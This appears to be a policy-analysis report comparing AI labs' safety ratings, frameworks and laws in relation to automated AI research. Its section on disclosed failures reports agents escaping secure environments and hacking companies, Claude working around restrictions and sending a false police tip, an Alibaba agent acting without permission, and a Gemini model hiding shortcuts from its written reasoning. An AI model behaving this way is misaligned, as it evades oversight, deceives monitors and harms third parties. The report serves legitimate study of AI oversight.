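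The companies differ most in governance, where Anthropic got a B and four companies got an F. They differ least in existential safety, which covers plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company scored above a D+ in that domain, and six of the nine failed. It contains the only indicator specifically about monitoring the AI systems that a company uses internally. The index is therefore a fairly weak measure of how carefully each lab automates its own research.

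### Scores since 2024

Six companies appear in all four editions of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, the first edition, came out in December 2024. Later editions include those from July and December 2025.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
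| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Range (highest minus lowest) | 1.48 | 2.02 | 1.57 | 2.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Average of the first three minus average of the last three | 0.83 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1.37 |

All three measures of distance are higher now than in December 2024. The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that "the gap between firms is widening". The range, the simplest measure, has since narrowed and widened again, and is no wider now than in July 2025. The difference between the two group averages has grown in every edition, though by very little in the second half of 2025.

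The gap grew over the whole period because the top scores rose. The best score went from 2.13 to 2.66, while the worst was 0.65 both at the start (Meta) and at the end (xAI). The leaders' average rose by 0.65 points and the other three companies' average by 0.11. This is fairly good news, since neither group's average fell.

The gap widened in the most recent period, between December 2025 and July 2026, when the leaders' average score fell by 0.04 and the others' fell by 0.18. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in the full ranking, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's change in rank exaggerates its improvement, because only 0.07 points had separated fourth from sixth in December. Meta's score rose by 0.22, less than half as much as xAI's fell. OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C because of a 0.03 fall in its score.

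### How much of the movement is real?

The institute has changed its method with each edition. The number of indicators went from 42 to 33, then 35, then 37, and the number of reviewers went from seven to six, then eight, then seven. The last two editions are the easiest to compare, because the institute kept all 35 indicators and added two to the current harms domain, on military use and on how companies handle serious incidents.

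In a rough recalculation that leaves out that domain and information sharing, and uses the published letter grades in the other four, the leaders' advantage over Meta, Z.ai and xAI grows from about 1.3 points in December 2025 to about 1.5 in July 2026. So the new indicators and the information-sharing grades don't seem to explain the recent widening by themselves. But an F can stand for any score below 0.7, and three more domain grades became Fs in July, so the true increase could be close to zero.

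Four reviewers, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell, have served on every panel. The institute could recalculate the trend from their grades alone to see whether changes in the panel affected it. Outsiders can't do this because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

DeepSeek's scores suggest that the index is very noisy. The company entered in July 2025 with 0.37, rose to 1.02 five months later and then fell to 0.47. Its safety practices are unlikely to have improved and deteriorated that much within a year. If scores for companies that disclose little can move by half a point without a change in safety practices, xAI's fall of 0.52 could be noise, and so could the whole increase in the range since 2024.

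Adding companies can also make the industry look more divided, even if no company has changed. Across all the companies in each edition, the range grew from 1.48 in 2024 to 2.33 in 2026, partly because Mistral joined in last place.

### Does the index reward openness or care?

Companies control most of the evidence about their safety practices. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell whether a company has poor practices or just discloses little about them, that it cannot verify companies' claims, and that it may undervalue safety culture because it is hard to measure.

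xAI answered the survey for the winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) but not for the 2026 edition, and Meta did the reverse. No other company in both editions changed whether it answered. Meta's information-sharing grade rose from D- to D+, while xAI's fell from C to D. Information sharing is one of six domains, so xAI's one-letter drop there accounts for about 0.17 points, or a third, of the fall in its overall score.

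Missing answers can also lower a company's scores in other domains, because reviewers have less evidence of what it does. They wrote that xAI showed "no evidence" of a meaningful safety team, which may mean that xAI has no such team or that it told them nothing about it. Missing answers don't explain every decline, however, because Z.ai answered both times and its score still fell by 0.24.

Some of the movement probably reflects changes in practice. Reviewers credited Meta with running more internal and external evaluations and analysing in more detail how its models could cause catastrophes. They criticised xAI for gaps in its testing, including a lack of data on whether its models could do AI research, which is a serious omission for a company that might automate its own research.

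The leaders' earlier rise has a similar problem. For the first edition, xAI and Zhipu answered the survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. All three leaders had answered by the end of 2025. The original penalty for not answering was one grade step in one domain, or roughly 0.05 points overall, so removing it explains little of the leaders' gain. The information in their answers may have mattered more. The winter edition credited Anthropic and Google DeepMind with better governance partly because they had shared details of their whistleblowing policies.

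A few indicators don't measure openness or care. One records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, but a lab could reject the ban and still test its code thoroughly.

Comparing labs across countries is even harder. The institute notes that it grades companies on self-governance and information sharing, which are less prominent in Chinese corporate culture, and that China already regulates advanced AI. It now explains Chinese rules to its reviewers, but a Chinese lab that follows strict rules without writing about them may still look careless to reviewers who rely on published policies.

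### Does the timing fit automation?

AI-led research can explain only part of the growth in the gap between the two groups. About two-thirds of that growth came between December 2024 and July 2025, and Claude still led almost none of Anthropic's research in February 2026.

The latest increase in the gap fits the amplification explanation better, but only in its timing. Anthropic's code output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, and the gap between the groups grew by 0.14 points. If amplification had caused the increase, the scores of the labs that automate most should have changed, yet Anthropic's barely moved during its steepest acceleration. The main change was a fall in xAI's score, and nobody outside xAI knows how much of its research is done by AI.

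Automation may have helped the three leaders become more careful while something else made them less so. All three had weakened their pledges to pause development, which would have lowered their grades. Krueger, one of the four permanent reviewers, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous" in a comment published by the Future of Life Institute. Although the reviewers' instructions set fixed standards, they may also expect more of companies as models become more powerful, so a company could improve without its score rising.

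A better test would compare changes in each lab's safety practice with changes in how much of its research AI does. The companies that have published nothing about automation would need to release figures, and nine companies would still be a very small sample.

### Other ratings and tests

SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, rated companies' written safety policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested how well the safeguards on four leading models resist misuse and compared the results in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

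| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | SaferAI's score for written policy | FAR.AI's test of safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34% | Held |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33% | Held |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20% | Failed |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21% | Not among the four |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16% | Failed |

The labs look closer together in SaferAI's rating, where the scores for these five companies span 18 points out of 100. Their index scores span almost half of the index's scale. SaferAI rates Meta slightly above Google DeepMind because Meta's policy commits it more explicitly to analysing risks and leaves less to the company's discretion. AI Lab Watch, a rating project that looks beyond written policies, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

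SaferAI also calculated that a company would score 54% if it copied the best existing policy on each criterion. On paper, Anthropic, the top scorer, could gain 20 points by adopting its rivals' best policies, which is more than xAI would gain by matching Anthropic's score.

The agreement at the top is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two ratings partly overlap. The institute took the indicators for its safety frameworks domain from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence. A company may also fail to follow a good policy. SaferAI reports that xAI released its Grok 4 model without the documentation it had promised.

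FAR.AI's test is more useful for judging the outcome gap, because it doesn't depend on what companies say about themselves. It is evidence of a real difference between Anthropic and xAI, but it also separates Google from the two companies the index places just above it. An attacker could get past the safeguards on either Google's or xAI's model for under $300. The test covers only one model per company and one kind of failure. A lab could have excellent safeguards against misuse and still let many faults into its research code.

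*New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026), a newer comparison, reports that leading models behave very differently as agents and that open-weight models do worst. This is consistent with the index, because several of its lowest-graded companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, release open-weight models.

Ranking the labs by openness gives yet another order. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) rates only what companies disclose, and open-weight developers score higher on it than closed ones on average. OpenAI, Google and xAI all scored zero for information about the models themselves, such as their size and design. The AI Safety Index gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing, largely because it covers other topics, such as incident reports and intended model behaviour.

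### What the better-graded labs have disclosed

Labs with good grades have still had serious failures. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described further cases, in which Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

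In one of these cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). Such delays matter more when research speeds up, because a fault that goes unnoticed for two months can affect twice as much work if the lab is working twice as fast.

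Google disclosed a training mistake the same month, in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. It had meant to penalise a model for taking shortcuts, but also applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. The model then openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the model by its written reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved.

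Also in October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents, and OpenAI has since widened its coverage.

These reports all appeared after the institute's July grades, so they did not affect the grades. They show that labs that are careful by the index's standards make mistakes that matter and can take months to notice them. They don't show that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have more such failures than xAI, DeepSeek or Mistral, because the public learns only about failures that someone finds and discloses.

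### Why labs that look and report can seem worse

As in the earlier two-lab example, a lab that catches more faults can look sloppier. Labs also choose what to disclose, which adds to the bias:

reported incidents = actual incidents × share detected × share disclosed

Suppose lab A has 20 incidents in a year. It detects 80% of them and discloses 75% of those, so the public hears of 12. Lab B has 60 incidents, detects 20% and discloses 25% of those, so the public hears of three. B has three times as many incidents as A but appears to have a quarter as many. If A improves its monitoring and detects all 20, it will report 15, and its record will look worse even though it had no more incidents than before.

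Automation could increase this distortion. If AI multiplies both labs' incidents by five and their reporting habits stay the same, A reports 60 incidents and B reports 15. B then appears to have 45 fewer incidents than A, up from 9, when it actually has 200 more, up from 40.

The July index contains a small example of how disclosure can attract criticism. OpenAI was the only company to explain how outside testing relates to its own internal use of a model. It said that testers had finished only after broad internal use, and the institute recommended that OpenAI assess risks before that stage. The institute made no such recommendation to companies that had not disclosed this information, although some of them may test even later or not at all.

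Size also distorts the record. A company whose chatbot has hundreds of millions of users will face more complaints, lawsuits and press investigations than a small company with the same failure rate. The institute's new indicator on serious incidents could therefore penalise popular companies, although it also covers how a company responded. Reviewers credited Alibaba with properly addressing an incident in which one of its agents had acted without permission.

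If a lab's reputation suffers whenever it discloses an incident, it has a reason to disclose less, much as Google's model stopped mentioning its shortcuts. Raters could reduce this incentive by giving labs credit for incidents they find and report themselves, and by asking how long each one took to discover. They could also count how often outsiders found a problem first, which would expose a secretive lab that rarely looks for problems. Tests like FAR.AI's avoid the problem of selective disclosure because they don't rely on a company's account of itself, but outsiders can run them only on models they can use. Labs run their research agents internally, so outsiders need permission to test them.

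## What do safety frameworks and laws require of automated research?

Outsiders judge how a lab runs its research largely by what the lab has promised and what the law requires it to disclose. Labs make these promises in safety frameworks, which are published policies that link dangerous capabilities to required tests and safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have each published one. The Future of Life Institute reports that Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek have not, and it has urged Mistral to publish a full one.

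The table compares Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (in force since July 2026) with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and the frameworks of Google DeepMind (September 2025), Meta (February 2025) and xAI (August 2025). A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough to use.

| Lab | Threshold for automated research | What must follow | Internal use | Who decides | Outside check |
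|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers, or doubles the pace of progress | Security projects, logs of all critical development work, alignment tests | Regular risk reports cover the most capable internal models | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | At least one outside reviewer |
| OpenAI | High: like giving every researcher a mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated self-improvement | High: stronger security. Critical: no further development until OpenAI has defined adequate safeguards | Critical models need safeguards during development | Leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group | At OpenAI's discretion |
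| Google DeepMind | AI substantially speeds up AI progress, or fully automates a research team's work | Stronger security and a safety case | Safety case before large-scale internal use | Internal councils | No independent audit |
| Meta | None; covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons | No specific rule | No specific rule | Senior leaders | No independent audit |
| xAI | None; covers misuse and loss of control | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

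Meta and xAI have since updated their frameworks, and Meta's now covers losing control of AI. But the institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI linking a crossed threshold to a release decision. They also could not tell who at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement, and they criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders overrule the Safety Advisory Group.

### How fast is too fast?

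Anthropic would consider its threshold crossed if its models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also consider the threshold crossed if AI capabilities improved at double the normal rate, automation was plausibly a large part of the reason, and the trend seemed likely to bring further acceleration.

"Double" means two years of normal progress in one. If a normal year multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9, a year at double speed multiplies it by 9 × 9 = 81. Progress must also be twice as fast as the fastest progress Anthropic has seen sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

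METR estimated in October that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. That pace is close to the threshold, but the estimate was uncertain and covered well-specified tasks, while the threshold concerns overall capabilities.

In July, Anthropic clarified that the threshold depends on the actual pace of progress, not on how much AI contributes to it. For example, if easy ideas run out and progress without AI would fall to half its old rate, but AI restores the old rate, the lab has not crossed the threshold, even though half of its progress now depends on AI. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement. However, the amount of work that people no longer do or read affects the quality of review even when progress is steady.

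OpenAI's Critical threshold requires much faster progress. One way to reach it is to produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that similar progress took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months. A lab that had exactly doubled its rate of progress could therefore meet Anthropic's speed test at only two-fifths of the speed OpenAI describes.

Bodkin and colleagues criticised the lack of limits on automation metrics. They cite a survey of 25 AI researchers by Field, Douglas and Krueger, in which 14 ranked automated AI research as a serious or primary risk. Researchers in the survey doubted that anyone could define an effective red line, and one argued that the more concrete a line is, the less well it tracks the real danger. That may be true of a sudden explosion in capabilities, but a lab could still set a simple limit on how much unread code it accepts.

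### What happened when models reached a threshold

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement and GPT-6.2 Sol as below that level, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI released both models on the same day as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which has sections on internal deployment and on how self-improvement could cause harm. The High rating did not prevent Astra's release, because OpenAI's framework allows release once safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

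Eleven weeks earlier, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) had rated the previous Astra model below High capability. In one test, the model tried to solve 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research that had each taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. It scored 78%, below the level OpenAI uses as a sign of High capability. Yet by August, OpenAI's agents were running for about three times as many hours as its researchers worked. OpenAI apparently sets a strict standard for what counts as help equal to a mid-career engineer's.

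OpenAI also does most of the evaluation of self-improvement itself. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that in the card for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, self-improvement was the only tracked risk without an outside evaluator. The GPT-6 Astra card lists outside tests of biological and hacking abilities but none of self-improvement.

OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold had a larger effect on its internal work. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Fortune (2026) reported that experts questioned why OpenAI had rated its newest model High rather than Critical for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI soon announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in its next model, Astra. *OpenAI's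 Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (Campus Technology, 2026) describes later tests in which Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the underlying computer.

Critical models need safeguards even before release, so OpenAI encrypted its saved copies of Astra and monitored all of the model's work with tools, alerting people who could stop it. It also required the model to pass alignment tests before internal use, restricted access at first, and paused any work that did not yet comply. This is the clearest case so far of a framework changing how a lab uses AI before release, but the model's hacking ability triggered the safeguards.

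Anthropic has not reported crossing its threshold for automated research. It judged the risk from Mythos 5.1 to be low because the model remained well below its human researchers and engineers. It had said much the same of Mythos 5 in June, and METR's testing supported that assessment. But Anthropic (2026) said in February that it was becoming harder to rule out having crossed an earlier version of the threshold, and that doing so required more subjective judgements than it would like. By August, models scored so near the top of its clearest tests that the tests could no longer detect improvements, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

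Outside review has had some effect. Anthropic argued in its February risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism of the argument does not show that the risk was high. METR (2026) then published an updated review that anticipated changes to Anthropic's report.

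The firmest requirement for outside review is narrow. Anthropic must get a full outside review when a risk report covers a model above the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. In other cases, its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold the company to its mission, can request a review. The Next Web reports that the Trust had not done so by August.

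The public can learn about an internal model well before its release. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier ones. The model may already have done weeks of research by the time the analysis is published.

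### How the pledges to pause weakened

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In May 2025, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* still made deployment depend on whether a model was safely below the next threshold or had the required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite dropped the promise to keep risk acceptable regardless of what rivals did.

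Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It thinks that once AI can automate research, every leading lab should be able to argue convincingly that even a team backed by a powerful state could not steal its models and cause a catastrophe, and that insiders, including the chief executive, could not misuse the models to cause one. It also thinks labs should be suspicious of their evidence, since AI systems may have produced much of it. Anthropic's own plan is more modest. It will run ambitious security projects, keep central logs of all critical development work and use AI to search those logs for problems.

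Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had once said it would not release any model above medium risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax safeguards if a rival develops or releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stricter than the rival's. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

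Anthropic's main reason is that one lab's pause might make the world less safe. If other labs continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the lab that paused could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic also says it cannot yet say in detail which tests or safeguards future models will need.

The institute's reviewers accused the labs of changing the rules they had set themselves and recommended that Anthropic restore its earlier commitments. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects labs to rewrite a threshold if a model crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but has technically not crossed it. Mowshowitz still wants labs to honour a threshold when the model that crosses it seems harmless, because a commitment is worth little if a lab keeps it only when it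 agrees with the result.

Anthropic's argument is reasonable if a pause would give the lead to a less careful company. But Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen when it changed the policy. It replaced a simple rule that outsiders could check with one that depends on its own assessment of its rivals. In return, the public gets regular risk reports, which may reveal more than the old rule did.

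### Tied to the least careful rival

Anthropic still promises to delay development or deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a model above the automated-research threshold and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it loses its lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

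The promise fails in the most worrying case, when several labs are close together and one is careless. Suppose Anthropic has five close rivals, and four are certain to demonstrate strong safety. If the fifth has a 10% chance of doing so, the second condition has only a 10% chance of holding. A careful but secretive rival could also prevent it from holding, because Anthropic needs evidence of its safety.

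OpenAI's clause ties its standards more directly to a rival's. In the earlier two-lab example, once AI has multiplied output, 5 faults a week escape at A, which catches 90% of its faults, and 25 escape at B, which catches 50%. If A only has to stay stricter than B, it could drop to catching 55% and let 22.5 faults a week escape. The gap between the labs would shrink from 20 faults a week to 2.5, but the total would rise from 30 to 47.5. This is the downward convergence described earlier, and it requires no change at B, the careless lab.

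These clauses permit lower standards but don't require them. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other situations too. If an argument about rivals' risks plays a major role in going ahead, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the decision. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some training until it had better monitoring. Most of that training has resumed, but some high-risk environments were to stay paused until people had reviewed them.

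The same conditions could also raise standards. If a law made every leading lab demonstrate strong safety, Anthropic's promise would require it to match them or wait. Anthropic has also promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could adopt it at a similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so. Such promises would spread better safeguards among the labs that make them, but they give a lab without a framework no reason to improve.

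A lab can also try to keep its tools away from careless competitors. According to a passage quoted from the June 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic limited how well Claude helps people build advanced language models, without telling users when the limits apply. Its stated aim was to avoid speeding up the people most willing to break its terms. Such limits could widen the difference in speed between labs, while leaving Anthropic to decide whose research AI may accelerate.

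### Which laws reach research before release?

GovAI notes that safety frameworks served as a basis for laws in California, New York and the EU. Those laws differ in how much of a lab's internal work they cover.

| Rule | Who it covers | Reach before release | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Catastrophic risks from internal use | $1 million per violation |
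| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar large developers | Similar to California | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for the most powerful | Risks from developing those models, but with a disputed exemption for research | 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| US voluntary testing framework | Developers of top models | Government access up to 30 days before release | None in the framework |

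California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, addresses internal use most directly. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. Developers must also regularly send the state summaries of how they assess these risks. But the law defines catastrophic risk by outcomes such as mass deaths or a billion dollars of damage that result from weapons, crimes committed by unsupervised AI, or loss of control, so a lab has no new duty just because it doubles its research speed.

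SB 53 also lets labs choose their own thresholds, and weaken them if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A lab that makes detailed promises therefore has more ways to break the law than one that makes vague promises, which may discourage careful labs from promising much.

Labs can reduce this risk by keeping their legal commitments in a separate document. Anthropic handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance frameworks. OpenAI (2026) published such a document in May, covering hacking, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The list omits self-improvement, which the company's voluntary framework tracks, though loss of control could cover some of the same dangers.

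New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California allows 15 days for most incidents. The shorter deadline could help with automated research, where a faulty agent can affect a lot of work in two weeks.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, including those that arise during development. Its Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of these risks. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026).

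But the Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it reaches the market. An explanatory passage in the Act also suggests that a model used only for internal processes may not count as being on the market. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments, and these cases could show how far the exemption extends. Some lawyers argue that it covers such tests, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). However, the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions. An agent that hacks another company clearly affects the real world, but it is unclear whether an accidental escape counts as real-world testing. The Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as December, according to a Reuters account of a Bloomberg report.

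In the United States, an executive order in June called for the voluntary framework and ruled out a licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) still describes the result as a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for more than two weeks, and OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) reports that the administration has refused to release information on the framework.

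Checks before release do little about automated research if the lab can already use the model internally. They can even increase the lab's lead. If a lab uses a model for two months before selling it and a government check adds another month, rivals that buy access wait three months instead of two. Bodkin and colleagues also argue that rules tied to public release miss the risks of automated research. They cite a proposal by Lifland and colleagues to make labs wait before using a new model for AI research.

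Rules that apply only to large developers leave another gap. In June, Anthropic (2026) proposed binding rules for developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. These thresholds spare small companies the cost of compliance, but a small lab with little review could automate its work with rented or freely available models and not be covered. The open-source data suggested that newer projects review much less of their automated output.

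### Is Mistral evidence that law fails?

Mistral is based in France and subject to the world's most extensive AI law, yet it came last in the July index. The institute called this "European dissonance". If law reliably narrowed the gap between labs' practices, one might expect a European company to do better.

This is weak evidence, partly because the institute stopped collecting information on June 3, two months before the Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models. The institute had also never graded Mistral before, so there is no earlier score to compare with. And the Act's duties depend on where a company sells its models, so Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have the same duties in Europe as Mistral.

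The grade could also miss changes caused by the law. Mistral signed the Code of Practice, which requires developers of the most powerful models to write a safety framework and give it to the Commission. Developers need to publish only a summary, and only where that would help reduce risk. Mistral could comply with the Code and still get an F for its framework from reviewers who rely mostly on public documents. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add their own safety controls. Those controls may make a customer's product safer, but they don't check Mistral's research code.

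Other companies' records do not show a clear benefit from signing the Code either. Meta refused to sign it in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Over the following year, Meta's index score rose and xAI's fell. The institute gave Alibaba and Z.ai a D- for safety frameworks and DeepSeek an F, although all three are subject to Chinese regulation.

A fairer test would examine what Mistral and other developers do now that the Commission can fine them. Researchers could test each company's models for the same safety faults before and after August 2026, so that companies wouldn't score better just for publishing more. For automated research, the Commission would also need internal records of how many AI-written changes people had reviewed and how many faults had gone undetected in review. If the research exemption covers those records, the Commission may have no power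 to demand them.

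## Does automation speed up safety research as much as capability research?

Advanced AI will need safeguards that nobody has invented yet, and a law can't require them until someone does. For instance, researchers still can't reliably tell whether a model that behaves well in a test would always do so or is behaving well only because it recognises the test. AI could speed up safety research, but it also speeds up the research that makes models more powerful. If it speeds up capability research more, dangerous abilities will arrive further ahead of the safeguards, at both careful and careless labs.

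### Getting protective technologies first

In 2002, the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea "differential technological development". It means trying to delay dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect people from the dangerous ones. For example, it would be better to have fast vaccine production before anyone can easily engineer a virus. In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration", which puts more weight on building protective technologies than on delaying dangerous ones.

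Bostrom and Buterin were concerned with which technologies society develops. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who now works at Anthropic, applied similar reasoning to the work AI does. His 2025 essay *AI for AI safety* describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces still more capable AI. In the other, people use trustworthy AI to improve safety, which lets them safely use more capable AI. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. Restraint is an option because he includes more than technical research in the safety loop. AI could also help people evaluate risks and slow development when necessary.

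In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) list other protective uses of AI. It could help people foresee problems, negotiate agreements between labs or countries, and counter particular risks. It could also automate safety research, which they think might keep up with more complex AI systems if it comes early enough relative to automated capability research. Only the labs can decide what their best unreleased models work on first, whereas anyone can build a forecasting tool.

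### How much of a lab's AI works on safety?

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also said safety research usually needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the figure probably understates the effort. A lab could have a fifth of its researchers on safety and still report a similar share.

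AI companies have made few promises about what share of their resources will go to safety in future, and those promises are vague. According to an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast recorded in October 2025, AI companies planned to redirect AI labour to safety at the critical time, but none had committed to a figure. OpenAI has pledged 20% of its compute to alignment, the part of safety research that tries to make AI systems follow human intentions. But ConductAtlas, a site that analyses company documents, found that the pledge doesn't specify how OpenAI measures compute, what period the pledge covers or how anyone could verify it.

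Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company shifted "a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems after its agents compromised its research systems in July. But restricting dangerous work doesn't automatically free computing power for safety research. In August, when OpenAI required its Astra model to run in more secure environments, the computing power for one kind of training on models of that class fell by 59% in a week. Increased training on other models offset about 85% of the fall, OpenAI reports. The figures don't show how much of that other training was for safety.

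### The tasks AI can't do

Suppose AI does a share p of a team's work k times as fast, and people do the rest at their old speed. The team's total speed-up is then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

Under Amdahl's law, the part of a job that isn't sped up limits how much faster the whole job can go. If AI makes 90% of capability work 20 times as fast, capability research as a whole goes 6.9 times as fast. If it speeds up only 60% of safety work by the same factor, safety research goes 2.3 times as fast.

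In this example, two labs have 100 researchers each. The careful lab has 20 of them on safety and the careless lab has 2. The table shows how many people each team would have needed to do the same work without AI. All the inputs are invented.

| | Careful lab, safety | Careful lab, capability | Careless lab, safety | Careless lab, capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 20 | 80 | 2 | 98 |
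| AI does 60% of safety work and 90% of capability work | 47 | 552 | 5 | 676 |
| AI does 90% of both | 138 | 552 | 14 | 676 |

When AI speeds up safety research less than capability research, the difference between the labs' safety efforts grows from 18 people's work to 42, but the careful lab still does ten times as much safety work as the careless one. The balance within each lab changes more. The careful lab goes from doing four times as much capability work as safety work to about twelve times as much, and the careless lab goes from 49 times as much to 145. In both labs, safety work falls to about a third of its former size relative to capability work.

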